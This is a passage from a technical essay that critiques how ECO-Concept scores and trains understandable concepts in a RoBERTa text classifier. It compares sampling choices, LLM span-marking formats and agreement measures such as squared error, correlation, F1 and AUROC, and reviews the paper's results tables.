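- two drawn with a probability proportional to their activation.

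The score is the share of passages that GPT-4o-mini classifies correctly. If the random passages are all inactive, as they usually will be, a judge that answers "no" every time gets 10 out of 14, or 71%. The random passages rarely resemble what the feature responds to, so a judge given even a fairly broad description will usually classify them correctly. Each passage counts for seven percentage points, so a single feature's score is very coarse, though the average over 1,000 features is more stable. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often hard to distinguish types of autoencoder with automated tests of this kind. Easy test passages may be part of the reason.

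The proportion of test reviews that contain the concept can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a concept activates in 5% of reviews, and that a marker with a broad summary marks something in 90% of these and in 20% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, 82% of the reviews it marks contain the concept (0.9 out of 1.1). In ordinary reviews, the same marker's figure is only 19%, because reviews without the concept far outnumber those with it. A reader who used the summary in the same way to find the concept in ordinary reviews would be wrong about roughly four in five of the reviews they marked.

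Near misses also matter in practice. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from closely related ones. To find near misses, a researcher could use the strongest examples of a neighbouring concept. They could also search the collection for words that activate the concept in its top examples, such as "superb", and keep the texts where those words don't activate it. This takes very little computation, because it only requires running the classifier. A language model could also write near misses, although these would resemble real reviews less closely.

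ECO-Concept probably needs near misses more than most systems do. Its concepts compete for each token, so "superb" before "head" may fail to activate the concept for taste because a concept for appearance matches it better. Which tokens activate a concept therefore depends on the other concepts, but GPT-4o writes the summary without access to their activations.

With the same budget of 100 texts, a researcher could use 25 top examples, 25 from the rest of the activation range, 25 random texts and 25 near misses. Reporting the four results separately would be important because a summary like "positive words" would do well on the first group and badly on the last. An average would hide that difference, which shows what is wrong with the summary.

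### Marks on the wrong tokens

Even with a good summary and well-chosen texts, the marks can end up in the wrong place. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that this happens because a generative model like GPT-4o-mini can only write more text, which a program then has to match with the original, whereas RoBERTa can directly label each token it reads.

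A list of ones and zeros is the most fragile format because each mark is identified only by its position. In the earlier fragment "Hazy gold, thick foam, bitter finish", the correct marks are 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0. If the marker skips the first comma, it returns 1 1 1 1 0 0 0, so the comma is marked 1, "foam" is marked 0, and "finish" has no mark. In a longer review, every mark after the omission would be one place too early, and the marks might not agree at all with a concept that responds to isolated words. Counting the marks catches this mistake, but not a skipped token followed by a repeated one.

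The two models also split text differently. RoBERTa might read "hoppiness" as "hopp" and "iness", with activations of 0.8 and 0.1, while GPT-4o-mini treats it as one word and returns a single 1. If a program copies that 1 to both pieces, the mark on "iness" looks like a large error. Sun and colleagues write of "tokens (words)", which overlooks the difference. The usual remedy is to record which characters each token covers and compare whole words, giving each word the highest activation of its pieces. This loses some detail, but we can't reasonably expect a summary in ordinary language to predict the activation of a fragment like "iness".

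Semin and colleagues compared several formats on tasks with known answers, two of which are useful here. In the first, the language model marks names of people, places and organisations. In the second, it finds a pattern in about 100 random words, but only where a condition holds, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it. This second task resembles marking a concept that responds to a word only in certain contexts. The table shows how well Llama 3.3 70B's marks overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

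| How the model marks a span | Names | Conditional pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole text with tags around the span | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Gives the positions of its first and last characters | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Gives positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Quotes the span | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Quotes the span and says which occurrence it is | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Llama is bad at counting characters, so giving positions only works when the text already contains numbers. Quoting works well for names, which seldom occur twice, but fails when the same words appear several times and only some of them count, as would happen in a review where "thick" first describes the foam and then the feel of the beer. Copying the whole text is the most reliable method across all the tasks, although it makes the output as long as the input.

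Language models tend to correct text as they copy it. Given the name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, Llama wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which no longer matched the source. Beer reviews are full of odd spellings, so a model marking them may well change "smoooth" to "smooth". Semin and colleagues solve this for quoted spans by letting the language model write only words that continue a passage in the source. This requires control over how the model chooses each token, which researchers have only when they run the model locally. For ECO-Concept, a simpler option would be to number the words in the prompt and have GPT-4o-mini return each number with its word and mark. This makes the output longer, but any omission is easy to find.

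None of these remedies helps when the marker chooses a span of the wrong length. A person asked to highlight how a beer looks might mark all of "a thick, creamy head" when the concept responds only to "head". Three of the four marked words would count as mistakes, even though the person understood the summary. A researcher could compare phrases instead of tokens, counting a marked phrase as correct if the concept responds anywhere in it. This would judge the summary more fairly, but it would also give a high score to a marker that highlights whole sentences.

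### How well language models mark text

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models, including GPT-4o, with human annotators on three tasks that resemble ECO-Concept's highlighting: finding errors in short texts generated from data, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. Overall, the models agreed only moderately with people.

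For the texts generated from data, the best models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two human annotators. On propaganda, where the models had to choose among 18 techniques, they did much worse. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.16, compared with 0.31 between the experts themselves, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

Some of the model annotations that disagreed with the human ones were still reasonable. The researchers judged a sample of 216 model annotations without knowing which model had made them, and considered about half correct. These correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 51%, even when differences in category were ignored. A similar check of 108 annotations by paid human workers found 45% correct. People and language models can therefore make different marks that are both defensible, and a marker's defensible highlights can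 likewise differ from a concept's activations.

When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3 made 3.4 annotations per text instead of 2.4, and its agreement score fell from 0.20 to 0.11. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, also made more annotations and had a lower agreement score. This is particularly relevant to ECO-Concept, which gives GPT-4o-mini only a ten-word summary and a general warning. Adding examples does not reliably help, since five worked examples improved Llama's score but lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

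More recent models still match human annotations of translation errors less closely than two rounds of human annotation match each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap score of 0.45 between the two human rounds, and 0.30 or 0.31 between people and each of four language models. The similar results for all four suggest that replacing GPT-4o-mini with another model might not help much on concepts this difficult to judge.

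Most concepts in a beer review are probably easier to mark than translation errors. In the experiments by Semin and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 88.9 on names and 14.2 on translation errors with the same tagging method. Marking "words describing how the beer looks" is more like marking names, and participants in Sun and colleagues' study mostly agreed with the highlights. Marking irony or faint praise would be more like marking translation errors, and the model could do it poorly even with a perfect summary. The test therefore favours concepts whose boundaries are easy to mark, and these are not always the ones that are easy to understand.

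Kasner and colleagues recommend checking a model's annotations against a sample that experts have marked by hand. In ECO-Concept, a researcher could do this by writing one summary for an artificial concept with a known answer, such as a list of colour words, and another for a subtler concept that people have already annotated. If GPT-4o-mini marks the colour words well but the subtler concept badly, then poor agreement on a subtle concept is weak evidence that the concept has no meaning.

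## Turning the marks into a score

Once the marker has finished, each token of a held-out text has both an activation and a mark for the concept. An agreement score reduces these two lists to one number. Researchers calculate this score in many ways, and the results can differ widely even for the same sentence.

This example again uses concept 7, an invented concept that responds to words about how a beer looks. In the table, *a* is a token's activation and *s* is its mark.

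| Token | The | beer | poured | a | hazy | amber | with | thick | white | head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *s* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people would call this a success, because the marks fall on the five tokens with the highest activations and miss only the faint activation on "poured".

### The squared error

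Sun and colleagues subtract the mark from the activation on each token and square the difference. They add up the squares within each text, then average these sums over the *N* texts:

error = (1/*N*) × Σ over texts Σ over tokens (*a* − *s*)²

They call the result a comprehensibility score, but it is an error, so lower is better. (In training they also weight each concept's error by the concept's importance to the classifier.)

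In the example, "poured" contributes 0.01 to the error, "hazy" 0.16, "amber" 0.09, "thick" 0.25, "white" 0.36 and "head" 0.16, for a total of 1.03. The error would be 1.63 if the marker had marked nothing and 5.83 if it had marked every token. The three errors are in the right order, but the nearly perfect marks improve on marking nothing by less than one might expect.

The error also grows with the length of the text. If a reviewer wrote the same sentence twice, the error would double to 2.06, although the summary would be just as good. Sun and colleagues describe their measure as a mean squared error, which would divide by the number of tokens, but the formula they print doesn't do this. Dividing would make a concept look better when most of the text has nothing to do with it. The example's mean error is 0.103 per token, and if the review continued for another 90 words that neither activate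 the concept nor receive a mark, the mean would fall to about 0.01.

### When correct marks cost more than none

If every activation in the example were half as large, the pattern and the correct marks would stay the same, but the error for those marks would rise from 1.03 to 2.61. The error for no marks would fall from 1.63 to 0.41, so a marker that marked nothing would then score much better than one that marked everything correctly.

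The reason is simple algebra. An unmarked token contributes *a*² to the error and a marked one contributes (1 − *a*)². The mark therefore changes the error by

(1 − *a*)² − *a*² = 1 − 2*a*,

which is negative only if *a* is above 0.5. In the original example, the correct mark on "white" (0.4) adds 0.2 to the error, and the mark on "thick" (exactly 0.5) makes no difference. Adding up 1 − 2*a* over all the marked tokens shows that marks beat a blank page only if the average activation on those tokens is above 0.5. Here the average is 0.56, so a drop of about 11% in the activations would be enough to remove the advantage.

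Such low activations are expected in ECO-Concept because it normalises the activations of all 20 concepts on each token to add up to 1. At most one concept can therefore exceed 0.5 on any token. If "thick" belongs equally to a concept for appearance and one for how the beer feels in the mouth, neither gets more than 0.5, so marking the word correctly can't lower the error for either concept.

Most of the error in the example comes from this difference in level. The marked tokens have an average activation of 0.56 and the unmarked ones 0.02. If the marker could write these two values instead of 1 and 0, the error would be 0.06. The other 0.97 arises because the marks can only be 1 or 0, while activations can fall in between.

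### Concepts judged meaningless

The squared error is even more misleading for concepts that GPT-4o could not summarise. ECO-Concept compares their activations with marks that are all zero, so their error is the sum of their squared activations. A meaningless concept with an activation of 0.05 on each of the ten tokens would have an error of 0.025. That is about one-fortieth of the error of concept 7, which has a clear meaning and nearly perfect marks.

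This suits training, where the aim is to reduce the activations of such concepts. But the same number is nearly worthless as a measure of how understandable the concepts are. Suppose that 12 of a classifier's 20 concepts have meanings and errors of 1.03, while the other eight are nearly silent and have errors of 0.025. The mean error is 0.63. If only four concepts had meanings and the other 16 were nearly silent, the mean would be 0.23. The second classifier would score much better because fewer of its concepts are understandable.

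When Sun and colleagues compare ECO-Concept with other methods, they use measures separate from the training error, such as the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning. A reader could still mistake the training error for a result in its own right.

### Other measures on the same sentence

Work on neurons and SAE features usually relies on Pearson's correlation instead, as Bills and colleagues did for simulation. Sun and colleagues mention this when they introduce their own measure, but they don't explain the change. Training needs a score with a gradient, which shows how a small change in the activations would alter the score. Correlation has one too, so this need wouldn't by itself explain the change. Atkinson and Feucht note that correlation is differentiable as long as the predicted activations stay constant, which let Bills and colleagues adjust directions to raise their scores.

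When the marks are only 0 and 1, the correlation has a fairly simple form:

*r* = (mean *a* on marked tokens − mean *a* on unmarked tokens) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / σ

Here *p* is the share of tokens marked and σ is the standard deviation of the activations. In the example, the correlation is (0.56 − 0.02) × 0.5 / 0.281, or 0.96. Halving the activations halves both the difference and σ, so the correlation does not change.

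A second group of measures treats the comparison as a matter of yes or no. The researcher picks a threshold and calls a token active if its activation is above it. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are active, and recall is the share of active tokens that are marked. If *T* tokens are both active and marked, *F* are marked but inactive, and *M* are active but unmarked, then

- F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*),
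- overlap = *T* / (*T* + *F* + *M*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Overlap is also called intersection over union. With a threshold of 0.05, "poured" counts as active but isn't marked, so F1 is 0.91 and overlap is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.3, both scores are 1. At 0.55, "thick" and "white" no longer count as active but are still marked, so F1 falls to 0.75. The lowest threshold is closest to the summary prompt's rule that any activation above zero is a match, but few readers would count "poured" as a real match for a concept about appearance.

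Ranking measures don't need a threshold. One is AUROC, which PRISM uses to score whole texts. For tokens, it is the fraction of pairs of one marked and one unmarked token in which the marked token has the higher activation, with ties counted as half. Another is average precision. The researcher ranks the tokens from highest to lowest activation, computes the fraction of tokens up to each marked token, including that token, that are marked, and averages these fractions. Both scores are 1 in the example because every marked token has a higher activation than every unmarked one.

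The measures differ more when the marks are wrong. The table compares the correct marks with a narrower set and a broader set. A summary about colour and clarity might produce the narrower set, and the broader set includes "beer" and "poured". F1 and overlap use a threshold of 0.3.

| Marked tokens | Squared error | Correlation | F1 | Overlap | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
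| The five correct ones | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "hazy" and "amber" | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| The five, "beer" and "poured" | 2.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| All ten | 5.83 | undefined | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined | 1 |
| None | 1.63 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| The five, with activations halved | 2.61 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The squared error is the same for the correct marks as for the narrow ones, because the marks on "thick", "white" and "head" change it by 0, 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. Leaving out these three marks also barely changes AUROC. Average precision is a perfect 1 when the marker highlights the whole sentence, while correlation is undefined in that case because the marks don't vary.

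F1 and overlap fall sharply in the last row because only "amber" is still above 0.3. A threshold tied to the concept's activations, such as half its maximum, would give 1 in both the first and last rows. The researcher should choose the threshold rule before looking at the marks, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever threshold gives the best result.

Correlation also has a weakness, because strong activations dominate it. Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.9 on one token of a ten-token sentence, 0.1 on three others and 0 on the rest. Marking only the strongest token gives a correlation of 0.99, while marking all four active tokens gives 0.56. F1 with a threshold of 0.05 reverses the ranking, giving 0.4 for the single mark and 1 for all four. Both rankings are reasonable, but reporting only the correlation would favour summaries that leave out the three weak activations,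 which make up a quarter of the sentence's total activation.

Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" had a correlation of 0.55, and "parts of individual names, especially last names" had 0.33. These scores come from graded predictions on a mixture of top and random texts, so they aren't directly comparable with a correlation from ECO-Concept's marks. But they suggest that a description with a correlation well below 1 isn't necessarily useless.

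### Which measures notice bad marks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took units in image and language models, with labels marking where each unit's concept is present, and damaged the labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random. This imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding more at random. This imitates an explanation that is too general, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

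A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues put the measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if this share was above 90% in both tests, on real units and on idealised ones that matched their concept perfectly.

The results for GPT-2 XL are the most relevant here because they compare activations and labels token by token. Each unit in this experiment is a neuron in the final layer that predicts one particular token, so the text provides the correct labels. The experiment used the neurons for the 500 most common tokens and about 205,000 tokens of web text. The table gives the share of neurons for which each measure detected the damage.

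| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 98% | 100% |
| Overlap | 98% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 49% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 2% | 17% |
| AUROC (do labelled tokens have higher activations?) | 29% | 100% |
| AUROC (do active tokens have higher labels?) | 96% | 49% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 39% | 30% |
| Correlation on top and random samples | 75% | 51% |

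Recall can't fall when someone adds labels, because the active tokens that had a label still have it. Precision, on average, stays the same when labels disappear at random, so it falls for about half of the neurons by chance. Across all their experiments, only five measures passed: correlation, F1, overlap, cosine similarity and a form of average precision that treats the active tokens as the correct answer. (The average precision in the earlier table treats the marks as the correct answer. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version borderline.)

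Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is active on 1% of tokens and the labels match it perfectly. Doubling the number of labelled tokens adds wrong labels on another 1% of tokens, so accuracy (the share of all tokens on which labels and activations agree) only falls from 1 to 0.99. For a concept that is active on 0.1% of tokens, it falls to 0.999. F1 falls to 0.67 and overlap to 0.5 in both cases, because neither formula counts the tokens that are inactive and unlabelled. Correlation falls to about 0.7. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens instead of their values, has a similar problem to accuracy because the many tokens unrelated to the concept largely determine the order. Oikarinen and colleagues list Anthropic's work on SAE features among the studies that used rank correlation.

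Squared error was not among the 18 measures, but its result can be worked out for activations that are only 0 or 1. Each token on which the mark and the activation disagree contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, so the mean squared error is 1 minus the accuracy, and accuracy fails both tests. ECO-Concept's printed formula sums the errors instead of averaging them, so irrelevant tokens don't dilute the total. However, the sum doesn't account for how many tokens were active. An error of 1 per review could mean that the marker missed one of twenty active tokens, or the only one.

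The last row of the table concerns OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random text. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and the correlation then failed the extra labels test. The same formula passes when the sample is uniform, which suggests that the failure came from the sample rather than the correlation. EleutherAI had already criticised simulation scoring as "biased toward recall". The sampling may also explain why Huang and colleagues found modest F1 scores for neurons that OpenAI's procedure had rated highly.

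A better measure would not make up for ECO-Concept's reliance on top-activating reviews. A researcher who adds random reviews can correct for the uneven sample by weighting each review by the share of the collection it represents. For example, if the 50 top-activating reviews come from the top 1% of the collection, they would together get a weight of 1%, and 50 random reviews from the rest would get 99%.

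A possible objection to both tests is that real summaries don't go wrong at random. A summary such as "words describing a drink" would lead to extra marks on related words, not arbitrary ones. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this for an image model by replacing the random labels with broader or narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and the same five measures passed. They did not repeat the check for text.

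Passing is also only a minimum requirement. In a second experiment, they scored both correct and incorrect explanations for units whose function they knew, and measured how reliably the correct ones scored higher. This measure is 1 if every correct explanation outscores every incorrect one, and close to 0 for guessing. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 over ten set-ups, against 0.81 for F1 and overlap, 0.72 for accuracy and 0.09 for Spearman's rank correlation. They think F1 did worse than correlation because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit. Correlation computed on top and random samples scored only 0.66.

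Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but it became almost useless at finding the correct explanations when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of concept units. The other measures did not change, so correlation is safer for a concept with a steady background activation.

Most of the units in this second experiment come from final layers or were trained to detect a named concept, so the ranking might differ for concepts a classifier discovers by itself. Correlation is still the best-supported single score, and F1 is a useful addition because it gives weak activations more weight.

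### What to report

For each concept, a reader needs the summary, the correlation, and the precision and recall at a stated threshold. Precision and recall are more informative than F1 alone, because low precision suggests that the summary is too broad and low recall suggests that it is too narrow. The entry for concept 7 might give the summary "words describing how the beer looks", a correlation of 0.96, and a precision of 1 and recall of 0.83 at a threshold of 0.05. If it also gives the squared error, 1.03, it should include the error for a blank page, 1.63, for comparison.

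Computing one correlation over the tokens of all the texts is better than averaging a separate correlation for each text. A text in which the marker found nothing has no defined correlation, so an average would leave out some of the worst failures. The combined figure also rises when marks are more frequent in the right texts, even if they are on the wrong words, so some control experiments split it into a part within texts and a part between them. The entry should also give the number of texts and of active tokens, because a recall of 0.8 is much less certain if it is based on five tokens than on 500. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole texts, since tokens from the same text are not independent.

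Results for a set of concepts should first state how many have no summary. If 12 of 20 concepts have summaries, and those 12 have an average correlation of 0.8, reporting only the 0.8 would reward a summariser that rejects every difficult concept. Counting the rejected concepts as zero lowers the average to 0.48, and both figures should be given. Scoring rejections as zero is the opposite of ECO-Concept's training rule, under which a rejected concept can have the lowest error of all.

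Averages also hide how the scores vary. Cunningham and colleagues report means over 150 features with 95% confidence intervals, which is sensible for a sample from a large dictionary. For a classifier with 20 concepts, a report can list every score. F1 for a single concept is 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), so both measures rank concepts in the same order, but comparing classifiers by their averages can give different results for the two measures. If one classifier has two concepts with overlaps of 1 and 0, and another has two with 0.5 each, the mean overlap is 0.5 for both, but the mean F1 is 0.5 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

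A score has to be reported with the name of its measure, because related tests use different measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses correlation for simulation and AUROC for detection and fuzzing. A score of 0.5 is fairly good as a correlation but no better than guessing as an AUROC.

van der Ben and colleagues also propose a short checklist for studies of this kind:

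- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection,
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them,
- the number of independent draws of examples,
- the name and version of the model that writes the descriptions,
- at least one measure of how stable the scores are.

They used the same model to score the descriptions in all their experiments, and the checklist has no entry for it. A report on ECO-Concept should add entries for GPT-4o-mini, the threshold, and how the method treats concepts for which GPT-4o found no relation.

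## Using the score to train a more understandable classifier

Most researchers who compute an agreement score only report it, but Sun and colleagues also use it to change the concepts. Their classifier first learns its task and its 20 concepts without feedback from a language model. It then continues training with GPT-4o-mini's marks as targets, so that the concepts match their summaries more closely.

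### From tokens to a prediction

The network computes the match between a token's vector **x**, which comes from RoBERTa, and each prototype **c** as follows:

match = (W₁**c**) · (W₂**x**) / √*D*

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and *D* is the length of the vectors. A softmax function then turns a token's 20 matches into activations. With only three concepts, and matches of 3, 1 and 1, an ordinary softmax would give activations of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. ECO-Concept uses a sparse version, which shrinks the small activations further so that each token belongs to only a few concepts.

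The classifier adds up each concept's activations over the text and multiplies the total by that concept's weight for each class. In the earlier sentence about a hazy amber beer, concept 7's activations add up to 2.9. Suppose its weights are 0.3 for a positive review and −0.2 for a negative one. Concept 7 then adds 0.87 to the positive score and subtracts 0.58 from the negative score. Every prediction is a sum of 20 such contributions, each of which a person can read.

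The classifier receives only these totals, so training for accuracy favours a concept that responds more to praise of a beer's looks than to criticism of them, even when a concept that covers any mention of looks would be easier to describe.

### Consistent and distinct concepts

A classifier can predict accurately even if one concept mixes several meanings or two concepts have the same meaning. The training loss therefore has two more terms. Both use a concept's feature vector for a text, which is roughly an average of the token vectors, weighted by the concept's activations.

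For each concept, the consistency term takes the *k* texts in the current batch with the highest activations and averages the squared distances between their feature vectors. If a concept covers foam in one review and price in another, these vectors will probably lie far apart, and training will pull them together. The distinctness term averages each concept's feature vectors over the same texts and is meant to push the averages of different concepts apart. The full loss in the first phase is

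loss = classification error + 0.1 × consistency + λ × distinctness.

The printed formula has a sign error. Sun and colleagues define distinctness as minus the squared distances between concepts, so that a greater distance would lower the loss. But they also give the weight λ as −0.01. The two minus signs cancel, so training with this formula would draw the concepts together. The error is in both the preprint and the published ACL version, and all five weights they tried, from −0.001 to −0.1, are negative.

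The paper's code probably has only one of the minus signs, since removing the term made the concepts less distinct on all seven datasets. On restaurant reviews, for example, the number of unique concepts fell from 12 to 6. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should make λ positive.

### The marks become targets

In the second phase, training adds a comprehensibility loss based on the squared error between marks and activations. It weights each concept's error by an importance β:

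β = (average total activation per text) × (sum of the absolute classifier weights)

comprehensibility loss = (1/20) × Σ over concepts β × error

With the invented weights above and an average total of 2.9, concept 7 has an importance of 2.9 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.45. Its error on the example sentence was 1.03, so it contributes 1.45 × 1.03 = 1.49 to the sum. A concept with an importance of 0.1 contributes only 0.58, even if its error is 5.83. Training therefore concentrates on the concepts that most affect the predictions.

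Sun and colleagues do not say whether they treat β as fixed when computing the gradient. If β is not fixed, training can also lower the loss by shrinking a concept's classifier weights, which reduces the concept's contribution without making it any clearer. The classification error, which is still part of the loss, would limit this.

The marks are fixed numbers, so no gradient has to pass through the language models. The squared error for each token has a gradient of 2(*a* − *s*), where *a* is the activation and *s* the mark, so training moves each activation towards its mark. In the example, "thick" has a mark of 1 and an activation of 0.5, so training raises its activation, while "poured" has no mark, so training slightly lowers its activation from 0.1. In this phase, training adjusts only the prototypes and the classifier, so it can change which tokens a concept matches but apparently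 not how RoBERTa represents them.

Training on the score can change a concept to fit a wrong summary. In the earlier example, a concept that responds only to praise for the taste was summarised as "positive words". GPT-4o-mini therefore also marks praise for the foam, and training will raise the concept's activation there. The concept may end up responding to positive words in general, which would make the summary accurate, but the classifier would lose a distinction it had learned from the data. Similarly, training on marks for "words describing how the beer looks" would weaken a useful preference for flattering words, which could reduce accuracy somewhat.

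Training pushes down the activations of a concept without a meaning, but the activations on each token must still add up to 1. If such a concept has an activation of 0.4 on the word "the" and training removes it, the other 19 concepts must take up that 0.4, although the word fits none of their summaries. The loss is smallest if this activation goes to concepts of little importance. Some concepts may therefore end up collecting filler words, which would help explain why every finished classifier still had at least three concepts without a meaning.

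At the end of each round, GPT-4o summarises the concepts again. If a concept's meaning has not changed, training freezes its prototype. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini marks the texts again using the new summary. The loop ends when all the meanings are stable, which took at most three rounds in the experiments.

Sun and colleagues don't explain how they decide that two differently worded summaries mean the same thing. The loop ended with some meaningless concepts left over, so "no relation found" must also eventually count as stable. Freezing a prototype doesn't keep its concept completely constant, because its share of each token still depends on the prototypes that continue to move.

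### Results on seven datasets

The table compares ECO-Concept's accuracy with that of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. It also compares ECO-Concept with three other methods on how many concepts, out of 20, GPT-4o found a meaning for. Sun and colleagues report these counts as shares, so one concept counts as 0.05.

| Dataset | RoBERTa accuracy | ECO-Concept accuracy | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx |
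|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 68.2% | 69.7% | 12 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Beer reviews | 88.2% | 88.5% | 17 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Hotel reviews | 98.1% | 98.1% | 15 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 13 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 14 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Real and fake news (Twitter) | 82.8% | 82.8% | 12 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Purpose of citations (SciCite) | 85.8% | 86.0% | 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

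Cockatiel and Concept-Shap look for concepts in an already trained RoBERTa classifier. Cockatiel splits the activations of the last layer into a few additive parts, and Concept-Shap searches for a set of concepts complete enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions. ProtoTEx, like ECO-Concept, learns prototypes while it learns the task.

The extra structure evidently reduces ECO-Concept's accuracy little, if at all. On the three datasets where a classifier could be trained on human labels for the concepts, ECO-Concept did at least as well as that classifier. Its small leads over RoBERTa are less certain. Sun and colleagues write that they chose the loss weights on validation data, but all 14 accuracy and F1 figures for the chosen setting are identical in the table for that search and in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether the main comparison used separate data. A lead of 0.2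 or 0.3 points could easily come from the choice of setting.

ECO-Concept has the most concepts with a meaning on six of the seven datasets, although it leads by only one on AG News. On Twitter, the exception, Concept-Shap has 16 and ECO-Concept has 12. However, many of those 16 repeat each other, and a language model counted only six unique concepts among Concept-Shap's 20, compared with 12 for ECO-Concept. ECO-Concept has the most unique concepts on every dataset.

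The third measure, topic coherence, rates whether the ten words that most activate a concept form a coherent topic. It uses how often words occur near each other in a collection of text, without judgement from a language model. ECO-Concept scored highest on six datasets, with values from 0.49 to 0.55, but on hotel reviews it scored 0.48 and Cockatiel scored 0.49. Sun and colleagues suggest that Cockatiel scored higher there because it extracts concepts from shorter sentences.

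The comparison was slightly uneven, because GPT-4o summarised ECO-Concept's concepts from ten examples and the other methods' concepts from five. This may have helped the other methods, since five texts share a theme by chance more often than ten do. A larger problem is that only ECO-Concept had trained on GPT-4o's judgements.

### How much the feedback adds

To isolate the effect of the feedback, Sun and colleagues compared the classifier from the end of the first phase, the finished classifier, and a control that trained for the same number of extra rounds without the comprehensibility loss. The finished classifier had the best concepts overall, and since the control trained for just as long, longer training doesn't explain the improvement. On some datasets, the control's concepts became worse than they had been after the first phase.

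Sun and colleagues think that the consistency and distinctness terms stop helping after a while. The feature vectors of an ambiguous concept can lie close together even when the texts mean different things, and further training on distances then makes the concept mix those meanings more strongly.

They show this comparison only as a chart, but another of their tables probably contains the numbers for the first phase. It reports what happens without the consistency term, without the distinctness term, and with "all". The "all" figures differ from the main results: accuracy is the same or slightly higher, and the concepts are generally slightly worse. This matches what Sun and colleagues write about the classifier before feedback, so "all" presumably means both of these terms but no comprehensibility loss. If so, the feedback had the following effects:

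| Dataset | Concepts with a meaning | Unique concepts | Topic coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 11 → 12 | 12 → 12 | 0.48 → 0.51 | 70.4% → 69.7% |
| Beer reviews | 14 → 17 | 13 → 15 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Hotel reviews | 14 → 15 | 13 → 14 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Film reviews | 12 → 13 | 12 → 13 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 93.8% → 93.7% |
| News topics | 13 → 14 | 13 → 13 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 94.5% → 94.1% |
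| Twitter news | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 83.2% → 82.8% |
| Citations | 11 → 12 | 10 → 10 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 86.0% → 86.0% |

The inference is likely but not certain, because the number of unique concepts in this table rises on three datasets, while Sun and colleagues write that the feedback led to more diverse concepts on two.

On this reading, the feedback gave most classifiers one more concept with a meaning and the beer classifier three more. The number of such concepts rose on six datasets and fell on none, which would happen only once in 64 times if rises and falls were equally likely, though a gain of one concept on a single dataset could easily be luck.

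The consistency and distinctness terms seem to matter more than GPT-4o's feedback. Of the 140 concepts across all seven datasets, 67 had a meaning without the consistency term, 74 without the distinctness term, and 87 with both. Adding the feedback raised this to 95. Cockatiel had 70, so most of ECO-Concept's lead was there before the feedback. Much of the distinctness term's effect comes from the citation data, where removing the term reduced the number from 11 to 3.

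The number of unique concepts is harder to interpret because the language model that counted them must have included some with no identifiable meaning. On restaurant reviews, it counted 12 unique concepts before the feedback, although only 11 had a meaning. On citations without the consistency term, it counted seven, although only five had a meaning.

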